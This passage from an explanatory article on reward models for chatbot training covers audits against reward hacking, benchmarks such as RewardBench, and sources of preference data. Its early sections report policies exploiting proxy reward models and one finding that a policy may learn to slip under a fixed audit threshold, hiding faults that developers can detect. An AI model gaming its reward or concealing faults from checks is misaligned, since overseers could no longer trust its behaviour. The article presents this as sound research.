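| Length penalty | 0% | 60.4% | 60% | 152 |
| Lower of Qwen and Llama proxies | 0% | 61.4% | 22% | 728 |

(A negative share means that the gold score rose more than the proxy score.)

Frequent, mild fines worked better than rare, severe ones. The severe fines halved the rent but barely improved the answers, probably in part because a few heavily fined answers dominated each update. Frequent audits also put more of the gold score into training, which could explain some of their advantage. Replacing the proxy score with the gold score in 5% of cases added 1.4 points to the win rate without fines and 4.3 points with them. But the researchers didn't repeat that check at 20%, and most of the improvement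 came between 2% and 5%.

Targeted audits checked answers that the Qwen proxy scored much higher than the Llama proxy did. They gave the best results short of using the gold score throughout, but they checked more answers than planned. The researchers had set the threshold to catch 5% of answers, and the proxies disagreed more often by the end of training. Per audit, random and targeted checks were about equally effective.

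A policy can also learn to evade a fixed threshold. Under targeted audits, 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below it, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The difference could be due to chance, and the policy clearly didn't evade the threshold on a large scale. More generally, Wang and colleagues warn in the forecasting study that penalising a policy for a fault that developers can detect may teach it to hide the fault.

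The length penalty and the two-proxy ensemble both did worse than no audit, but these results don't rule out either remedy. The researchers chose the strength of the length penalty in a 150-step trial, where answers stayed close to their original length of 240 tokens. By step 600, answers had shrunk to 152 tokens, so the penalty was probably too strong for a longer run. The ensemble took the lower of two scores from models with different pretraining, which should have reduced shared errors. It cut the rent, and its gold score was slightly higher than without it (1.78 compared with 1.67). It did worse only by the judges' preferences, and there were just two runs, with quite different win rates.

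### Choosing a repair before training

Testing a repair with a full training run takes a lot of computation, so developers want to predict which repairs are worth trying. In the forecasting study, Wang and colleagues did this by applying the covariance rule to rent instead of a feature such as length. A negative covariance between rent and the change in score predicts that the repair will reduce rent.

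For the six edits in the main analysis, the forecasts ranked the effects on rent over steps 20–30 with only one neighbouring pair in the wrong order (Spearman correlation 0.94). By step 200 the correlation was −0.77, and most of the edits that had looked best were among the worst, although the forecasts for formatting and length still held.

A short trial run wouldn't have avoided the mistake, because the actual ranking at step 25 was also nearly the reverse of the ranking at step 200. The reversal recurred when the researchers equalised the spread of the rewards, and again when they used GRPO.

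The forecasts were more accurate for the repair developers are most likely to make, replacing the reward model with a better one. For three such upgrades, they correctly predicted less rent and higher gold scores early in training, and the predicted order of the three was still right at step 200. This is encouraging, but a random guess would order three items correctly one time in six.

The same calculation also ranked 13 earlier repairs, including audits and length penalties. The researchers already knew how those runs had turned out, so this wasn't a true forecast. The correlations were 0.91 to 0.99 for rent but only 0.28 to 0.51 for the gold score, so a developer who picked the repair with the lowest predicted rent could still end up with a worse chatbot.

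Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The policy moved furthest after edits that made headers and bold type less rewarding, and rent later rose most where the policy had moved furthest. Wang and colleagues tested this with matched increases and decreases in the reward for formatting. The policy again moved further after the decreases, but the gold score didn't fall with the distance. For now, they recommend tracking the KL divergence and recalculating the covariance partway through training.

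## How reward models are tested

The most direct way to test a reward model is to train a chatbot on its scores and ask people whether the chatbot improved. That takes a full training run and thousands of human votes, so developers usually start with a quicker test. They give the reward model a prompt with two answers, one of which they know to be better, and check whether it scores that one higher. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it orders correctly, which would be about 50% for random guessing.

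Accuracy may be a poor predictor of how good the resulting chatbot is. A pair counts as correct whether the scores are 1.01 and 1.00 or 3 and −3, but the size of the gap affects how training changes the policy. The test pairs may also be very different from the answers the policy writes during training. A reward model that badly overrates one answer in a hundred loses hardly any accuracy, but a policy can learn to give that answer all the time.

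### RewardBench and its saturation

Before 2024, developers mostly tested reward models on comparisons held out from preference datasets, where disagreement between annotators limited accuracy to about 60–70%. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first shared test, RewardBench. Most of its 2,985 pairs differ in a way that someone can check. For example, one answer has working code and the other has a bug, or one answers the question and the other answers a slightly different question well. The best open model at the time, ArmoRM, scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9% on ordinary chat and 76.8% on the harder chat pairs.

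Scores on RewardBench soon approached the maximum. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 97.8 for their best model. They compared 31 leading open reward models and found that those scoring over 90 on RewardBench did not reliably do better on newer tests than those scoring about 80. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data.

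Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran the expensive test of training a chatbot with each of nine popular reward models. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. For each reward model, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with another of the 16 and used the pairs to train a separate copy of Llama with DPO. They then put the nine copies on Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes in September 2024 without knowing which chatbot was which.

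The copy trained with Athene-RM-70B had the highest Arena rating, 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. The largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B, produced the lowest-rated copy. Across the nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with lower Arena ratings.

The researchers chose mostly high-scoring reward models, so the differences between them were small, and a correlation based on nine data points can easily change sign. The negative correlation therefore doesn't show that a better RewardBench score makes a chatbot worse, but a developer clearly couldn't use the scores to choose among the leading models.

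Frick and colleagues built a replacement called PPE. It has 16,038 votes from Arena, plus 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each that a program can mark right or wrong. Its best measures had a correlation of 0.77 with the final ratings. Accuracy on individual votes predicted the ratings best, while the reward models' overall rankings of 20 well-known chatbots barely predicted them. A reward model's score in its worst category also predicted the ratings better than its average score did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area.

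PPE has an advantage in this comparison because it uses Arena votes to predict other Arena votes. Frick and three of the other researchers had also helped build Athene, the winner, but the voting was blind, so this is unlikely to have affected the result.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people typed to chatbots. In five of its six domains, the reward model must score the one right answer higher than three wrong ones.

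| Domain | Prompts | Right answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Is accurate | Contain factual errors, often subtle |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys an added rule, such as avoiding the letter u | Break the rule |
| Maths | 183 | Is correct | Are incorrect |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or helps, as the request deserves | Get this wrong |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question |
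| Ties | 102 | Several are right | Several are wrong |

In RewardBench 2, a reward model must usually score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. If a model scores the correct answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, it scores it above all three only 73% of the time. This is part of why leading models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

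The researchers checked the maths and safety items by hand. For factuality, they used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and discarded the items on which the two disagreed, about 30% of the total. This check can miss misconceptions that both chatbots share, so a reward model with the same misconceptions wouldn't lose points for them. For precise instructions, all four answers to a prompt come from the same chatbot, so that a well-written answer that breaks the rule isn't compared with a poor one that follows it.

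The ties domain tests the gaps between scores. One prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and many wrong ones. Suppose a reward model gives red 3.0, green 1.5, violet 1.4 and brown 1.2. All three right answers score above the wrong one, which earns the model part of the credit. But red scores 1.6 points above violet, while violet scores only 0.2 above brown, so the model loses the rest. A policy trained on these scores would learn to say "red" every time before it learned much about avoiding brown.

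The table gives some of the leading scores that Malik and colleagues published in 2025.

| Model | Type | Average | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Open scalar model | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Trained judge | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed chatbot as judge | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 81.1 |
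| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Open scalar model | 76.5 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed chatbot as judge | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Open scalar model | 76.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 88.3 |

The leader has only 8 billion parameters, and its advantage comes largely from its training data, which the next section describes. An experimental version trained on more data reached 86.5. The scores for closed chatbots used as judges are probably a little low, because they often gave several answers the same number when asked for ratings, and safety filters may have blocked some prompts. The researchers tried two ways of prompting each judge and reported the better result.

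Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models and found that scores depended on the starting model. With the same preference data, the best reward model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, and the best one built on Meta's chat version scored 72.8. Training for two passes through the data sometimes helped, although the usual advice is to stop after one.

Skywork's models still ranked first in some comparisons published in 2026. In June, *Support Vector Rubrics* gave Skywork the highest average over three benchmarks, 90.3 compared with 87.2 for the paper's own rubric-based judge. The judge scored much higher on RewardBench 2's test of precise instructions (81.9 compared with 64.1) and much lower on safety (72.4 compared with 96.7). In September, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) listed the experimental Skywork version first on RM-Bench, which tests whether style affects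 how well a reward model judges content, but its score of 96.0 dates from 2025. AI judges are also improving. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Skill-RM* that a judge that selects suitable rubrics, reference answers and code checks for each prompt consistently outperforms ordinary judges.

For newer closed chatbots, the best published figures come from an easier version of the test. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) split each group of four answers into three pairs and left out the ties domain. It reported 93.4% for GPT-5, 93.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 92.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures can't be compared with the table above, because guessing gets 50% on pairs. All three companies have since released stronger models.

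### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues used an SFT-only version of Tülu 3 to generate 16 answers to each prompt in seven standard tests of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following. For each prompt, each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. Of the benchmark's domains, factuality was the best predictor.

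The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak chatbot for this because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that it hardly mattered which answer a reward model picked. The 113 reward models also ranged from very bad to very good, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The test scores are therefore likely to be less helpful to a developer choosing between two good reward models for a strong chatbot.

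To test reward models in reinforcement learning, researchers used each of 17 reward models to train the same Tülu chatbot with PPO. The chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and the version the Allen Institute had trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 50–69 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
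| As above, but with very low scores | 3 | 6–42 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 66–67 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69–73 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A very low RewardBench 2 score predicted a very poor chatbot. Among the nine well-matched reward models, though, differences in score above about 50 had almost no effect on the chatbot. The best chatbot came from a reward model that scored 55.6. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score of all 17 was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, but PPO training with it barely changed the chatbot's score, which ended at 54.5.

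Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should come from the same lineage. In their experiment, belonging to the same model family was evidently not enough, since Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a Llama base model and differ only in their later training. The researchers didn't try a reward model from an unrelated family, such as Qwen, because different families divide text into tokens differently, which complicates the training. Wang and colleagues did mix families in the study of rent described earlier, and they found no consistent benefit from matching them.

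Nobody has established why lineage mattered so much here. Malik and colleagues found, using eight chatbots' answers to 977 prompts, that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model, but that alone doesn't explain a failed training run. The three mismatched reward models also share one starting point, so the problem could be specific to Llama Instruct. Lowering the KL penalty didn't fix it. The researchers advise developers to apply the recipe of a top reward model to their own chatbot rather than simply download that reward model.

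An earlier experiment also found that a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling better than those of reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning with PPO. Copies with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies.

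The most informative test pairs also depended on how the reward model was used. For best-of-n sampling, they paired a middling answer with a poor one. For PPO, which pushes the policy further, they paired a very good answer with a middling one.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can still be nearly useless for reinforcement learning if it gives almost the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write.

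In the simplest kind of policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each answer, the first training step (leaving aside the KL penalty) changes the number for answer y in proportion to

π(y) × (r(y) − average score)

Suppose the policy gives answers A, B and C a third of the time each and almost never writes gibberish. A is the best answer, then B, then C.

| Answer | Probability | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
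|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| B | 33% | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| C | 33% | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Gibberish | Almost 0% | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Model 1 ranks every pair correctly, while model 2 reverses B and C. The average score is 0.5 for both, so the policy's push toward A is 0.33 × 0.01 with model 1 and 0.33 × 0.5 with model 2, which is 50 times as strong. Putting both models' scores on a common scale wouldn't change this much, because most of model 1's range separates gibberish from everything else.

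Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the reward variance, the average squared distance of a score from the mean, over answers drawn from the policy. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model can work well for training one chatbot and badly for training another. A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score can't reflect this difference.

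To test the theory, the researchers trained a chatbot with 2.8 billion parameters, using proxies for an open reward model, ArmoRM, whose scores they treated as the true reward. One proxy was a flattened copy of ArmoRM, which ranked every answer correctly but gave scores that were closer together. Five others were ordinary reward models, which ordered only 59–66% of the chatbot's own answers correctly but whose scores had about three to six times the variance. The chatbot improved significantly more slowly with the flattened copy than with the less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation with the improvement in true reward was 0.83 for variance and 0.94 for a combination of variance and accuracy.

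For the first couple of passes, one of the imperfect proxies worked better than ArmoRM itself. The advantage was temporary because the true reward levels off sooner with a proxy and may then fall. Variance mostly affects how fast the policy changes, while accuracy affects whether those changes improve it. In a second experiment with public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise with it.

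Some training algorithms should reduce the problem. GRPO rescales the scores, so models 1 and 2 in the example would affect training about equally strongly, though the rescaling would also magnify any noise in the tiny gaps. Razin and colleagues report that even with GRPO, the best reward model varied from one chatbot to another.

An accurate AI judge can also teach badly if it often picks the right answer for a bad reason. For example, when a user says a presentation went terribly, a judge may prefer the kinder reply because it has bullet points. Lai and colleagues trained a Qwen chatbot with each of two judges, which scored 87.9% and 88.5% on their version of RewardBench 2. The chatbot kept improving with the first judge and collapsed with the second, although its reward rose steadily in both cases. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of the second judge's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared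 with 20.1% for the first.

Across the judges tested, accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of only 0.38 with the quality of the chatbots trained with them. Counting a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also sound raised the correlation to 0.92. The measure is promising, but the comparison covers only a few judges, and the researchers had trained two of them to give sound reasons. Gemini 3 Pro scored best on this measure, which is unsurprising because it wrote the reference reasons and decided whether other judges' reasons matched them.

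### What the public tests leave out

A high general score doesn't guarantee good results on a particular task. In Ma and colleagues' test of personal preferences, Skywork's leading 8-billion-parameter model lost to the older, smaller InternLM2-7B in two of three subject areas. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, found a rank correlation of 0.63 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-n results in counselling. The correlation for PRMB's own scores was 0.70, but it tested too few reward models for the difference to be meaningful. The title of *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) makes a similar point about social bias.

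The largest omission from the tables above is the private reward models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use to train their chatbots. The closed models listed there are finished chatbots that researchers prompted to act as judges. Claude Opus 4's score of 76.5 measures how well that chatbot compares answers, which may have little to do with the preference models Anthropic used to train it. The companies could test their reward models quickly, since RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run on a typical model with 8 billion parameters. But a published score would give outsiders only part of what they need to know, because a reward model's effect also depends on the policy it trains.

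## Why good reward models are hard to build in the open

Developers outside the largest companies mostly lack good preference data. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model, and the algorithm in that recipe is public. The standard loss fits on one line, and more elaborate versions haven't clearly improved on it. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI compared reward models derived from the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Every version with a modified loss had a lower average score than the version with the standard loss, though the closest was only 0.2 points behind.

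### Buying comparisons

Suppliers such as Scale AI charge a lot for human comparisons. Lambert puts a small contract at about $500,000 for six weeks of deliveries. The buyer discards much of the early batches and hopes the data will visibly improve its model by the fourth or fifth week. A first-time team may not see that improvement, and then it spends the last weeks paying for comparisons between answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data they never used in a final model.

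Companies that train large chatbots can afford such a contract, but most university groups can't. Even buyers with enough money may have to wait, because suppliers have a limited number of labellers and, Lambert reports, favour buyers with large budgets, influential brands or the prospect of bigger orders later. Buyers have to book maths and coding specialists weeks ahead, so a team whose model is late can't easily postpone the work. Some suppliers didn't deliver what they had promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action. This is one practitioner's account, and Lambert doesn't name the companies in those disputes, but he has worked at two of the main open developers, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI.

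A team that gets good data may still not be allowed to publish it. Lambert warns that suppliers' default terms often prohibit publication in the fine print. Lambert's *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, in Interconnects, reports that Hugging Face bought data under several contracts and intended to publish it, but legal discussions and "corporate loopholes" delayed some releases and stopped others. Suppliers have a reason to restrict publication, because a free public copy could replace their next sale.

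These terms seem to be negotiable, at least for some buyers. Hugging Face published No Robots, a set of human-written example answers that it commissioned, and Nvidia published tens of thousands of comparisons that it bought from Scale AI and a second supplier. A small team with one contract probably has much less bargaining power than Nvidia.

### Why comparisons go out of date

Human-written example answers stay useful for years, because any base model can learn to imitate them. Comparisons become outdated sooner, because developers prefer on-policy data, in which the answers come from the model they are training. Lambert notes that people use the term loosely for preference data, so answers from a closely related model also count.

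*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why training a reward model on old answers is a problem. A reward model can rarely reproduce people's judgements exactly, so training finds the version with the smallest errors on the answers in the data. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy's answers, and a different version would fit the new ones better. Even unlimited comparisons of the old answers wouldn't solve this.

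The earlier length example shows how bad the mismatch can get. Quality peaked at 200 words, but a reward model that had seen only answers of 50 to 150 words learned to add one point per hundred words. If it can learn only a straight line, training it on answers of 250 to 350 words would teach it to subtract about one point per hundred words instead. A million more comparisons of short answers would only make its estimate of the first slope more precise. A reward model flexible enough to represent the whole curve could in principle learn it from short answers alone, so the problem should shrink as reward models get better.

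Experiments mostly support the preference for on-policy data. *CroCo* (2026) trained a multilingual chatbot, EuroLLM-9B, with DPO on preference pairs made from its own answers, and this method came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings. When *CroCo* repeated the procedure with answers from a different model, aya-3B, the gains were at most 1.7 points, and scores often stayed flat or fell slightly. This doesn't seem to be just because aya-3B is a third of the size and writes worse answers. It did well when it trained on its own answers, and *CroCo* reports that the effect appears regardless of which model supplies the outside answers.

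*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found the opposite in some cases. Training on its own answers didn't always help the paper's chatbot, Zephyr-7B, but training on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct did. The paper concludes that the quality and diversity of the answers also matter, and that the mismatch between old and new answers may not be the main factor. The two results may be compatible. If a weak chatbot's answers are all mediocre, it can't learn much from comparing them, but it can learn from a stronger model's answers. Once it has caught up, comparisons of its own answers are more likely to address the mistakes it makes.

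Both of those studies used DPO. The evidence about separate reward models is also mixed. Malik and colleagues got poor results from reward models with a different lineage from the policy, but Liu and colleagues succeeded in reinforcement learning with reward models trained on answers from many models. The table shows average scores on four chat tests.

| Stage | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
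| After supervised fine-tuning | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| After RL with Skywork's old 8B reward model | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| After RL with the new 4B reward model, built on Qwen | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| After RL with the new 8B reward model, built on Llama | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| The developer's own chat version | 40.2 | 51.2 |

The best reward model for training the Qwen chatbot was built on Llama, though it was also twice the size of the alternative. A reward model therefore doesn't always need to come from the same model family as the chatbot it trains. Old comparisons put open developers at a disadvantage, but a broad, carefully checked dataset can make up for much of that and still produce good results.

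### What developers have published

Lambert's claim that no open model has come with its full human preference data and collection methods may be slightly too strong. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, based on the book, makes the milder claim that very few have. Whether the stricter claim holds depends on what counts as an open model, since Nvidia has published reward models together with the human comparisons and labelling guidelines behind them. For full chatbots, the stricter claim fits the recent DeepSeek and Nvidia releases described earlier, whose reports give few details of the human labels.

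OpenAI published its labelling instructions for InstructGPT but later deleted them, according to Lambert, who recovered a copy and put it online.

The best public example of human preference data is Nvidia's HelpSteer series. Wang and colleagues describe the largest set, HelpSteer3-Preference, which has 40,476 comparisons. About 46% are general requests, 22% are about code, 20% are in languages other than English, and 12% are about science, engineering or maths. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked on it. Scale AI supplied most of them, and a company called Translated supplied those for the multilingual part. Labellers needed a relevant degree for science questions and experience as software engineers for code. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use a chatbot.

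Nvidia published the data under CC-BY-4.0, a licence that allows commercial use with credit to the source. The release includes the individual scores and written reasons, so outsiders can check more than the final label. But they can't study the full range of opinion, because Nvidia filtered out much of the disagreement.

The data also shows the influence of suppliers. Scale AI's labellers most often called one answer "better", while Translated's verdicts clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its labellers to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the answers differed less in quality. A developer who bought from only one supplier could not have noticed this difference.

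Even Nvidia had trouble getting the data it wanted. In a related part of the project, labellers had to edit answers according to written feedback, but many edits ignored it. The dataset card for *HelpSteer3* attributes this to Nvidia's failure to explain the requirement clearly. The supplier redid some of the work, and Nvidia used the failed edits as examples of what not to do.

A dataset of human preferences doesn't have to be large to be useful. HelpSteer3's predecessor had only 9,125 comparisons, but *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained with them ranked first among more than 140 on RewardBench in October 2024. However, these datasets become outdated. The answers in HelpSteer3-Preference came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, some with only 2 billion parameters. A developer can give the same prompts to a newer model, but then has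 to pay somebody to judge the new answers.

Combining the available datasets doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public datasets and another on all of them together. The table gives some of the results. The first column of scores gives the average over seven benchmarks, and the second gives accuracy in predicting votes on Arena.

| Training data | Average | Arena votes |
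|---|---|---|
| Preference mix for OLMo 2 1B | 69.4 | 63.1 |
| All datasets combined | 68.9 | 65.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 68.8 | 64.4 |
| HelpSteer3 | 68.2 | 65.5 |
| 100,000 Arena votes | 61.7 | 69.4 |
| Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons | 44.8 | 41.9 |

The combination did slightly worse than the best single dataset. But Malik and colleagues found that combining two carefully assembled mixes, Skywork's and Tülu's, beat either one alone for every base model they tried. Skywork's mix helped more with safety and staying on topic, while Tülu's helped more with factual accuracy. So combining datasets seems to help when they are good and cover different things, but the worst public datasets probably cancel the benefit.

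### Feedback from users

Companies with popular chatbots can collect many preferences from ordinary use, even if few users take part. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one in a thousand of them, a hypothetical rate, had compared one pair of answers each week, OpenAI would have received 500,000 comparisons a week, about 12 times as many as HelpSteer3-Preference contains.

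Having more comparisons gives companies only a small advantage, because gains grow very slowly with the number of comparisons. User feedback is also risky to train on, as the flattering GPT-4o and the chatbot that kept saying goodbye showed. The freshness of the feedback may matter more than its quantity. Every comparison is between answers that the company's current model has just written to real users' prompts, so the company gets on-policy data as a by-product of running its service. Outsiders can't tell how much any company gains from this, since it may not train on the feedback at all.

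Outsiders have partial substitutes. WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations that ends in April 2024, contains real prompts but no comparisons. Arena has released some of its votes, and in Liu and colleagues' test, a reward model trained on 100,000 of them predicted other Arena votes better than models trained on any other dataset. But the same model averaged poorly across the seven benchmarks, so learning what visitors like is evidently not enough to make a good general reward model. Lambert's lecture reports that Arena's business of testing models for companies reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of launch. This gives Arena, the best-known public source of user preferences, a commercial reason to be careful about what it gives away.

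### Labels from AI models

A team that can't afford human labellers can ask a strong chatbot to choose between answers. Lambert reports that many new teams do this or download an existing reward model. UltraFeedback and Nectar, two popular datasets from 2023, used GPT-4 as the labeller.

Wang and colleagues warn that OpenAI's terms of use can restrict the commercial use of data labelled by GPT-4. This matters for reward models because a company might use one trained on GPT-4's choices to train a competitor to ChatGPT. The publisher of such a dataset can waive its own rights, but presumably not OpenAI's. Wang and colleagues compare nine public preference datasets and rate five as freely usable by companies. The other four are the only ones that rely at least partly on AI labels.

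Nvidia took care to keep HelpSteer3-Preference clear of these restrictions. Many of its prompts came from people's conversations with ChatGPT, so Nvidia replaced ChatGPT's side with text from other models. It took answers only from models licensed for commercial use, and signed a separate agreement with the French company Mistral to publish answers from two Mistral models. One drawback is that the dataset contains no answers from the leading closed chatbots, so a reward model trained on it has to judge answers of that quality without any examples of them in its training data.

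AI labels also limit quality. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on RewardBench, well below the best reward models trained on human data, and it tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, although they had the strongest AI models. The labelling models have improved a lot since then, so the limit on quality is probably higher now. The legal limit depends on what the companies allow.

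### How Skywork got around most of these obstacles

Liu and colleagues concluded that open reward models and preference datasets had improved little since September 2024, because 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench closely resembled one another. Many of the leading models were part of Skywork's first release or built on it. For that release, Skywork had assembled about 80,000 preference pairs from public sources, including Nvidia's HelpSteer2.

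For its second generation, Skywork-Reward-V2, the company gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources instead of buying comparisons from a supplier. More than 99% of the pairs contained prompts or answers written by AI models. The company named the collection SynPref-40M and checked it in two stages to try to work out which labels to trust.

In the first stage, people and AI models labelled fewer than a million pairs. For each pair, a language model noted the kind of task, whether one answer was objectively better, how controversial the choice was and what a good answer should contain. Human labellers followed detailed rules to check some of these notes and choose the better answer. They had to check facts with a search engine and have an AI model run any code. AI models labelled other pairs by themselves. Liu and colleagues called the human-checked labels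 gold and the AI labels silver.

They trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. Its mistakes determined which pairs to label next. If the reward model gave the correct answer a probability p of winning, the system looked for similar unchecked pairs:

number of similar pairs = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

The team therefore brought in eight similar pairs for each one the reward model got wrong, but only one for each it got right with 90% confidence. Several AI models then voted on each new pair, after seeing up to eight similar examples that people had labelled. The team repeated this cycle eight times.

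The second stage covered everything else and involved no people. If the main reward model's preference matched a pair's existing label, the team kept the pair. Otherwise, AI models decided. The team also trained a separate reward model only on human-checked pairs, and used it to confirm labels that the main reward model or the AI models also supported. This left 26 million pairs.

The resulting reward models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM, the best earlier open model. INF-ORM still scored higher than the 1.7-billion-parameter model on both versions of RewardBench. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8. In a preliminary run, a model of that size had overtaken INF-ORM after training on only 290,000 of the checked pairs. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs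 to the starting data had produced almost no improvement.

Benchmarks may overstate how good these models are, because both they and Skywork's labelling favour pairs with a clear winner. On a private set of human judgements, the 8-billion-parameter model matched the human choice 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and only 71.0% for the small model that beat INF-ORM.

### How much depended on people

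People checked only a small share of the pairs, but their work accounted for most of the improvement. When the team repeated the first stage without human guidance, the average benchmark score levelled off at about 74 to 75. With human guidance it reached 79.0, or 83.0 when the team also reversed labels that seemed wrong.

The instructions and tools mattered more than human judgement alone. In a smaller test with a starting score of 71.0, labellers who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. Giving them the AI-written notes raised it by 1.1 points. The full procedure, with search engines and AI assistance, raised it by 3.2 points.

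The team also relabelled its gold pairs in different ways and measured how often the new labels matched the old ones.

| Labelling method | Objective choices | Subjective choices |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The gold labels came from people who had AI tools and AI-written notes, so this comparison puts people without those tools at a disadvantage. It is still good evidence that a small number of careful human labels can make AI labels much more reliable.

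Stronger AI models might need less of this help. The team's labelling models, voting together as one judge, averaged 86.0 on the benchmarks, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter reward model. This group included newer reasoning models that were too expensive to run on millions of pairs. Liu and colleagues say they hadn't been able to test fully automatic labelling with models of that kind, so the plateau at 74 to 75 may reflect the labellers they could afford in 2025 more than the limits of AI labelling in general.

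### What it cost and what Skywork released

The human labelling was cheap. Fewer than 20 trained labellers, some of them unpaid co-authors of the paper, produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 each. That is roughly 80,000 to 120,000 annotations for between $8,000 and $84,000, far less than Lambert's small contract.

The automatic part probably cost more. The paper's budgeting example uses a price of $0.01 per pair for the second stage, which would come to $390,000 for 39 million pairs. Training also needed 64 H800 chips, which are Nvidia data-centre processors. Many university groups would therefore still be unable to run a project of this size, though they might manage a smaller one. Liu and colleagues suggest that a careful team could match INF-ORM for $50,000. They allocate the whole budget to 50,000 human labels and 500,000 guided AI labels,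 with no money left for the several million automatically checked pairs they also list. But 550,000 pairs would still be more than the 290,000 that were enough in their own test.

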